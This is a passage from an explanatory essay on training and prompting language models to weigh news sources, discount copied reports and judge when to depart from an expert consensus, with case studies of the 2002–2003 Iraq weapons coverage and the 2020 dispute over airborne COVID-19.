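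Grouping pages by origin should therefore come before any of these estimates. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews Astute RAG, a system that groups compatible claims and records where each came from. Leaving those source labels visible raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, so labels alone evidently don't guarantee that a model will use them well.

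### Labels and attention

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use such labels. They marked each document as high, medium or low in credibility and put the mark in the prompt. In one test, models answered 480 multiple-choice news questions from sets of articles in which three-quarters were fakes. The labels correctly gave the fakes low credibility. These are the shares of correct answers:

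| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 41% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 43% | 28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 18% | 21% |
| LLaMA-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning | 33% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B trained to use labels | – | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B trained to use labels | – | 61% |

Without special training, credibility labels helped some models but hurt the largest LLaMA model. The training used about 15,000 examples. For each, GPT-3.5 received the correct answer and wrote an explanation that referred to the documents' credibility. The smaller model then learned to produce that explanation.

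The table also shows that most of LLaMA-2-7B's improvement, from 21% to 38%, came from fine-tuning on questions and documents without labels. Training on labels and explanations added six points, but on questions whose answers change over time, it raised the score from 59% to 83%.

During training, the labels reflected only how well a passage matched the question, but the models still used them successfully when they reflected a source's reliability instead. A developer can therefore change how the labels are calculated without retraining the model. But the model also learned to follow labels whatever they measure, even when they are wrong.

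Pan and colleagues argue that labelling low-credibility documents works better than discarding them, because ratings are imperfect and discarding will sometimes remove a useful page. But they compared their trained model with untrained models that were given only the documents left after filtering, so some of the difference must come from the training.

Software can also adjust a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text contributes as the model processes the next word. It can multiply the attention on each page by a credibility score, or block passages that a classifier rates as unreliable. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and neither corrects for copied reports when the copies come from credible outlets. If a ministry's denial and eight newspaper copies of a wire report all have the same score, and the model attends to them equally,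 the copies get eight-ninths of the attention before and after the adjustment. Dividing each copy's score by eight would give the denial and the wire report equal shares.

Huang recommends testing such methods on cases where the passage they emphasise is wrong. If the passage gives a false date, making the model rely on it more makes the answer less accurate, even though it matches the passage more closely.

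### Learning which sources were right

A model may learn which sources to trust without any labels or instructions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings that stood for two sources. One source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.

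The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions to show which were true. The model absorbed statements from the previously reliable source more readily, and used them more when answering questions. The effect was small but consistent, and stronger in larger models. The model had learned to distinguish the sources in the first round of training and carried this over to the second, where nothing rewarded it.

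The researchers also tested imperfect sources, a good one that was right 95% of the time and a bad one that was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, even though the questions and answers in training contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. It had learned to judge statements by the source's name even when better evidence was available. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could similarly come to trust sources that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings appear to support.

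On one test, the model learned statements from a source it had never seen before even better than those from the reliable source, and the researchers couldn't explain why. This would be a problem in a news model, because anyone can start a new site.

These experiments used artificial data, and nobody seems to have shown how strong the effect is in ordinary training on news. Later work has mostly taught the behaviour directly. Pan and colleagues did this with labels, and Schuster and colleagues did it for repetition.

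### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference between sources. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to answer as if nothing had been repeated. They froze one copy of the model, the teacher, and trained an initially identical copy, the student, by adjusting a small set of added weights.

Each training example has two versions. In the plain version, two tables from different sources give conflicting values, such as two dates of birth. In the repeated version, one of the tables appears twice. The teacher answers only the plain version and the student answers both. Training then reduces this loss:

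loss = 0.2 × (gap between teacher and student on the plain version) + 0.8 × (gap between the teacher on the plain version and the student on the repeated version)

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer because a table appears twice.

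Suppose the teacher assigns the government's date a probability of 70% on the plain version. The student assigns it 65% on the plain version but only 40% when the rival table is repeated. The two gaps are about 0.006 and 0.184, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.15, nearly all of it from the repetition. After this stage, the researchers ran another 200 training steps with only the first term to restore more of the original preferences.

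The training set had 1,500 examples built from 12 invented entities, with newspapers and named individuals as the sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, so the student had seen neither kind of source in training. A run took less than an hour on one graphics card. The table shows averages over seven runs, in percentage points:

| Conflict | Preference for government, before → after | Effect of repeating the other claim, before → after |
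|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

In the first conflict, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second, the effect fell by 78.3% and the preference grew. Before training, one repetition was enough to overturn the preference for government in both conflicts. After training it was not, although the margin against social media was only about two points.

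These results came from combining training with a prompt that told the model to identify which sources support each answer and assess their credibility. Schuster and colleagues report only the combined effect, so the contribution of the training alone is unclear. In other models, credibility prompts without training weakened the effect of repetition but rarely removed it.

The method may also teach a model to discount independent confirmation. After training, the model's response to two separate tables from different accounts was much closer to its response to one table naming both accounts. That is correct if the second account copied the first, but if the second account checked the claim itself, its report should count as further evidence. None of the training examples contained independent confirmation, so they didn't teach the model to distinguish the two cases. The tables were also word-for-word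 repeats, so the result may not carry over to news copies, which are often rewritten.

### A reward based on pairs

A developer could avoid teaching a model to ignore all additional reports by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. The news would be invented, so that the developer knows what is true and the model can't answer from memory. In these examples the model starts at even odds and each outlet, unless stated otherwise, is right on 80% of such claims:

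| What changes within the pair | Right confidence, first prompt | Right confidence, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet's record drops from 80% right to 60% | 80% | 60% |
| The outlet's name changes but its record doesn't | 80% | 80% |
| One report becomes three copies on different sites | 80% | 80% |
| Three articles with one origin become three with separate origins | 80% | 98% |

The targets come from Bayes' rule. The third target assumes pure copies, so a developer who includes newspapers that sometimes check a story should allow a small rise. Some of the copies should be reworded, and the prompts should show where copies came from as real pages do, such as through a credit line or a shared quotation. If every prompt gave the number of origins, the model would learn to rely on that number and might do no better on real news.

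The reward can compare the model's change in confidence with the right change. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are a better measure of these changes than percentage points. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80% but one of 90% only to 97%, although the evidence is the same. In log-odds, both changes are 1.39. The penalty for a pair could be the squared difference between the model's change and the right one.

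If two extra copies raise a model's estimate from 80% to 95%, its log-odds rise by 1.56 when they should not change, so its penalty is 2.4. A model that ignores every additional article gets no penalty on that pair. But on the pair that changes the number of origins, it stays at 80% when its log-odds should rise by 2.77, so its penalty is 7.7. Training on copies alone would reward this model for ignoring additional articles, which makes it worse at weighing evidence.

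The pairs test only for changes, so the model also needs a penalty for being wrong about each claim. This can be the squared difference between the probability it states and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average penalty is lowest when the model states the claim's chance of being true. If that chance is 80%, a model that says 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, and one that says 100% has an average of 0.20.

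Rewarding only correct yes-or-no answers would not work as well. A model that is 80% sure and one that is 98% sure should both answer "yes", so the reward would give a model no reason to distinguish three copies from three origins. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured what this kind of reward does to small models in a puzzle game. A familiar tool normally works, and after it fails the model must decide whether the rules have changed. The correct probability of a change was 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Before training, the models chose the other tool with probabilities of 22% and 56%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning, those probabilities were 10% and 77%. The models made better choices, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence.

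Reinforcement learning also can't reward behaviour that a model never tries. In the puzzle experiments, the model made a group of attempts at each problem, and it could learn to switch tools only from groups in which at least one attempt switched and succeeded. A run needed about 35 such groups for an even chance of learning to switch. A news model will probably face the same difficulty, though the number will differ. If it almost always jumps to 99% after three copies, there will be few good attempts to reward. The developer could first fine-tune it on worked examples, much as Pan and colleagues did, and then use the reward to refine its judgement. A graded penalty also helps, because an answer of 95% scores better than one of 99%.

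Zhang and colleagues used similar swaps to test models, but nobody seems to have trained a model on all four kinds of pair.

### What the model might learn instead

The most likely failure is that the model learns which outlets' names to trust without learning why. Real training data encourage this because Reuters is usually right, and a model can score well by memorizing that. The results at 95% reliability show how a name can outweigh evidence. Developers can shuffle outlets' names between good and bad track records during training, then test the model on outlets it has never encountered. They should also include cases like AP's Poland alert, where less prominent sources had better evidence.

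A model may also learn to reject everything from a low-rated source, which would appear to work on a training set in which tabloids are always wrong. The remedy is to include tabloid reports that deserve some belief, and a few that deserve a lot, such as one that reproduces a genuine signed letter. Filtering retrieved passages can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that Self-RAG, which has a model assess the passages it retrieves, did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval on conflicting documents (47.8% against 49.2%). They suspect that it discarded too much of the contradictory evidence.

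A model trained to trust sources labeled "high credibility" may also trust a page whose author typed that label into the article. The software should supply real labels, including those about copying, in a part of the prompt that web pages can't write to, and training should include pages with forged ones. Adding a forged label to a page should never raise the model's confidence in the page's claims.

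Training a model on labels from outlet ratings passes the raters' biases into its weights, where they are harder to find. A developer can correct a table of ratings in minutes, but correcting a trained model means training it again. It seems safer to train the model to use whatever record it is given for a source, and to keep those records in a table outside the model. Where possible, the records should be based on checked claims rather than reputation. The developer can then test for political bias by swapping the leanings of otherwise identical outlets and seeing whether the model's confidence changes.

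## When a model should depart from the consensus

A model that weighs sources well will sometimes find that a consensus is weaker than it looks, or wrong. It can then report the consensus with less confidence than the sources express, or contradict it. The arguments for deference mostly count against contradicting the consensus, which requires much stronger evidence than reporting it with less confidence.

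### The case for deference

Agreement among credible sources is usually a better guide than one reasoner's judgment. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 92% of the time. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that it is hard to tell when real groups meet these conditions. Miller also describes a more modest argument that science, despite its biases, is still the most reliable route to the truth, so laypeople have no better option than to trust a scientific consensus.

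A model can read the research itself, so it isn't quite in a layperson's position. But suppose the consensus is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the model's own judgement is right on 90%, with unrelated errors. They would disagree on 14% of questions, and the consensus would be right in about two-thirds of those cases. A model that always followed its own judgement would therefore do worse than one that always deferred. To do better than both, it has to identify where the consensus is wrong, which takes specific evidence and not just confidence in its own reasoning.

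A model's mistakes also spread further than a person's. A doctor with an eccentric theory misleads some patients, while other doctors give different advice. A popular model can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. If it reports the positions in named sources, at least anyone can check the answer against them.

### The case against it

A majority can be less reliable than a single person when people share a source of error. If misleading evidence leaves each of the 11 people with only a 40% chance of being right, then by Condorcet's arithmetic the majority has only a 25% chance.

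The medical consensus on peptic ulcers was wrong for about thirty years from the mid-1950s. Doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused them, but bacteria cause most of them. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria couldn't live in anything so acidic. And drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria, then cured himself with antibiotics, to get the theory a hearing. He and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

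The philosopher Aviezer Tucker doubts that many different biases would all happen to favour the same false belief. Miller replies that this makes only complete agreement unlikely, not near-agreement. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is under 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. This calculation assumes that everyone leans strongly one way, so it shows that a mistaken consensus can form but not how often one does.

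Experts sometimes hide their disagreements, too. In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. According to research that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

Even a consensus formed in good faith lags behind new evidence. A fixed list of credible sources can lengthen the delay if it leaves out the people who have that evidence. Whoever writes the list also decides whose objections the model will give weight to, so the disputes over bias in outlet ratings matter.

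### When agreement signals knowledge

Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. The other explanations are luck, something that systematically misleads everyone, and a decision to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Under Bayes' rule, a consensus that would have formed whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence for the claim.

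Miller sets three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The parties share standards. They mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A UN conference on population in Cairo in 1994 produced a consensus document that left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings, so it may have covered up disagreement.
- Varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't.
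- The parties are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

A thought experiment shows why Miller adds the third condition. Suppose that studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies are as varied as before but much less convincing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scientists would reach this consensus with probability 0.9 if passive smoking were harmless and 0.1 if it were harmful, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If the industry's money raises the second probability to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5.

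Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks that stricter methods of assessing evidence can do this without social diversity, and that too much diversity can make assessment harder. Even if he is right in principle, a model can find out who funded a study or sat on a committee more easily than it can judge a hundred studies, so the third condition is worth checking. But Miller gives no cut-off for any of the three conditions. A consensus that does badly on them deserves less confidence but may still be true.

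### Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, much of the American press reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004) quotes Daniel Okrent, the public editor of *The New York Times*, who wrote that the paper had made the threat seem "unmistakable". The article describes a general failure by the American press, so comparing newspapers would have done little to help a reader spot the error.

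Many of the stories traced back to a few sources. The Austin Chronicle's *Too Little, Late at 'Times'* (2004) reports that when the paper's editors reviewed their coverage in May 2004, they found that several stories had relied heavily on one circle of Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles. Okrent also blamed unnamed government sources, according to the Mail & Guardian's *New York Times duped by Pentagon ‘cunning’* (2004). The exiles and officials count as one source, not two, wherever the officials got their information from the exiles. Many in both groups also wanted the public to believe the claim.

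On September 8, 2002, the *Times* reported, citing US officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television later that day to support the government's case, so the same claim reached the public twice.

The newspapers' incentives made their Iraq coverage worse. VOA News' *US Newspaper Admits Faults in Iraq War Coverage* (2004) quotes the editors' admission that some staff were "too intent on rushing scoops into the paper". The New York Times' *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004), the text of the editors' note, describes an Iraqi "scientist" who later called himself a military intelligence official. The Times never followed up on whether his claims were true.

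The consensus did badly on all three of Miller's conditions. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered three kinds of weapon, and evidence for one was not evidence for the others. The stories drew on similar kinds of informant, and newspapers with different politics competed for access to the same officials.

A careful reader could have noticed much of this at the time, because many of the articles attributed their claims to defectors and unnamed officials. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain, were publishing doubts from inside the US government by the autumn of 2002. UN inspectors, who returned to Iraq that November, were a separate source of evidence. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium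 purchases from Niger were not authentic.

The inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's old chemical and biological stocks, so nobody outside Iraq could be sure they were gone. A good answer in March 2003 would have been that the nuclear claim was doubtful and the chemical and biological claims were unconfirmed. It would have been overconfident to say that Iraq had no such weapons, even though that turned out to be right.

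### Airborne spread of COVID-19 in 2020

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". The WHO said the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to travel more than about a metre, and through contaminated surfaces, so people should wash their hands and keep their distance. If people also inhale the virus from shared air, ventilation and well-fitting masks matter too.

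*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) examines how the droplet theory kept its influence. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the theory back to the early twentieth century. Researchers who had argued publicly for airborne spread helped write each paper, so the papers' interpretations need more caution than their dates and quotations.

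A careful reader in late March 2020 could have found good reasons for doubt. According to an early paper in *Nature* on the Chinese outbreak, airborne transmission was possible, though so were other routes. Some Chinese health announcements in February had described the virus as airborne. On March 9 the Japanese government asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, because its contact tracers had found clusters of infections where all three occurred together, though it admitted that the evidence was incomplete. In April a modelling group told the British government's scientific advisers that the virus probably spread in aerosols, according to testimony at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) by Barry Jones, who chairs a group that campaigned on the issue. The public may not have seen that advice at the time.

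By July, anyone who followed the news could have known about the dispute. On July 6, a group of 238 scientists published an open letter arguing that the virus spreads through the air in particles small enough to travel long distances. Three days later, the WHO answered that nobody had demonstrated this kind of transmission. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation* describes how Canadian reporters explained why the experts disagreed.

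Several countries' health agencies gave much the same advice as the WHO, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Greenhalgh and colleagues suggest that Western agencies quickly aligned with the WHO partly because its message was so emphatic. The WHO relied largely on one expert group, mostly hospital clinicians. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* adds that this group engaged only to a limited extent in 2020 with evidence about how the virus physically moves. When its members defended the droplet theory in a paper that summer, they cited transmission within one family, one hospital case with no virus in the air samples, and one flight on which nobody caught the disease.

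Some of the main evidence for droplets also had a likelihood ratio close to 1. People mostly caught the virus at close range, but both theories predict that, because exhaled aerosols are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Researchers had trouble finding live virus in air samples, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that nobody had managed this for measles or tuberculosis either, which doctors accept as airborne.

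The official view failed Miller's conditions in a different way from the Iraq stories. Infection specialists and aerosol scientists did not share standards. Infection specialists wanted randomised trials and thought any particle above 5 microns fell quickly to the ground. Aerosol scientists relied on physics, outbreak investigations and animal experiments, and put the boundary nearer 100 microns. The WHO also commissioned a review of airborne transmission with no aerosol scientists among its authors. Infection specialists had reached a consensus, but it did not extend across all the fields with relevant knowledge.

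On April 30, 2021, thirteen months after its tweet, the WHO acknowledged that aerosol transmission was important. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* later called Britain's initial guidance on preventing infection "flawed" because it hadn't properly considered airborne spread. This finding is useful support for Greenhalgh and Jimenez because the inquiry was independent of both sides.

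In March 2020, the published evidence justified saying that the question of airborne spread was open and that the WHO's tweet was too confident. A model should not have gone further and declared the virus mainly airborne.

### Agreement among experts and among news reports

The Iraq stories were mostly about particular facts, such as what Iraq had bought or hidden. The COVID dispute was about how a virus generally behaves. A model should look to different sources for each:

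| | Scientific question | News event |
|---|---|---|
| Who can know | Researchers in all the relevant fields | Witnesses, participants and people who hold the documents |
| What counts as a separate origin | Different data or a different method | A different witness, document or recording |
| Where to start | A recent review of the evidence | The latest version from an outlet with its own source |
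| What to watch for | One field speaking for several | One unnamed person behind many pages |

Fifty newspapers that report a WHO announcement add nothing to the scientific case for it, and an eminent virologist has no special knowledge of whether a finance minister has resigned. Some questions need both news reports and technical experts. News reports could help establish whether Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, but judging whether the tubes suited uranium enrichment required engineers who understood centrifuges.

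Scientists also depend on one another more than good witnesses should. A large research community divides up the work, and its members accept results they haven't checked themselves. Miller thinks this dependence lets them reach a better conclusion together than any of them could alone, and criticises Alvin Goldman's account of independent experts for overlooking that benefit. A model should therefore check that climate scientists' conclusion draws on several sets of measurements, and that outsiders have been able to challenge those measurements. It shouldn't expect every climate scientist to have measured the temperature separately.

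A scientific consensus can exist despite a few dissenters. Tucker would require complete agreement among experts, but by that standard there would be no consensus that HIV causes AIDS, because a handful of scientists deny it. To find out whether a consensus exists, a model can survey the research. Naomi Oreskes did this for climate change by classifying the abstracts of scientific papers, and found none that supported the sceptics' position. Counting citations is quicker but less reliable, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them.

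### Rules for the answer

These rules let a model follow a consensus without overstating it:

1. Report the consensus and the main evidence for it.
2. Name the origins as well as the outlets.
3. If there is only one origin, say so.
4. Give serious dissent space in proportion to its evidence, however many pages repeat it.
5. Contradict the consensus only on evidence that the user can inspect, such as a document, a dataset or a specific error in a calculation. Report the consensus as well.
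6. If the evidence isn't strong enough for the question, say "unconfirmed".

To apply the fourth rule, a model needs some way to recognise serious dissent. Useful signs are that the dissenters work in a relevant field, have published their evidence, and have raised an objection that the majority hasn't answered. The aerosol scientists showed all three signs in July 2020. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS don't, so an ordinary answer about HIV needn't mention them. Dissenters' financial interests matter too, since companies sometimes pay people to raise doubts. Stephen Downes quotes Miller's warning that manufactured dissent can damage knowledge.

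The fifth rule will sometimes stop a model from giving a correct answer, because the model may have good grounds that it can't show. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make sense when errors are severe or when individual judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions apply when a model contradicts medical experts in front of millions of people. A model that has doubts but can't point to evidence for them can still express less confidence, provided it labels this as its own assessment.

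### How the stakes change the threshold

How sure a model needs to be depends on what the user will do with the answer. If the user is just curious about the finance minister, a model that is 80% sure can answer with "probably". For a medical decision, the model has to consider how much harm each possible mistake would do.

An action that brings a benefit B if a claim is true and does harm C if it is false is worth taking when the probability of the claim is above C/(B + C). Opening a window might bring 20 units of benefit if a virus is airborne and cause one unit of discomfort if it isn't, so it makes sense at any probability above about 5%. Stopping a prescribed heart drug because of one new study might bring one unit of benefit if the study is right and do 20 units of harm if it is wrong, so the study would need to be more than 95% likely to be right.

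When the stakes are high, a model can therefore recommend a precaution on weaker evidence, but require stronger evidence before recommending that someone abandon a treatment. The stakes shouldn't change the probability it reports. A model that thinks there is a 30% chance that a virus is airborne should give that figure to both a curious student and a nurse, but give the nurse more advice about masks.

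The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a low threshold for precautions. It says future guidance should treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is enough evidence to rule it out. But precautions can have drawbacks. High-grade masks were scarce in early 2020, and in 2021 a group of 109 health professionals in Quebec warned that wearing them for long periods could cause headaches and skin lesions. These drawbacks count more against requiring the masks everywhere than against opening windows.

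On July 10, 2020, a model could have told a user with a lung condition who asked whether COVID-19 was airborne:

> It may be, and I'd take precautions. The World Health Organization says the virus spreads mainly through droplets at close range, and that nobody has demonstrated airborne spread in everyday settings. This week more than 200 scientists disputed that in an open letter, citing studies of how people exhale the virus. The question isn't settled. Because your risk is higher, I'd avoid crowded indoor spaces, open windows when you have to share a room, and keep your distance. Your doctor can tell you which mask is safe with your condition. This isn't a reason to change your treatment.
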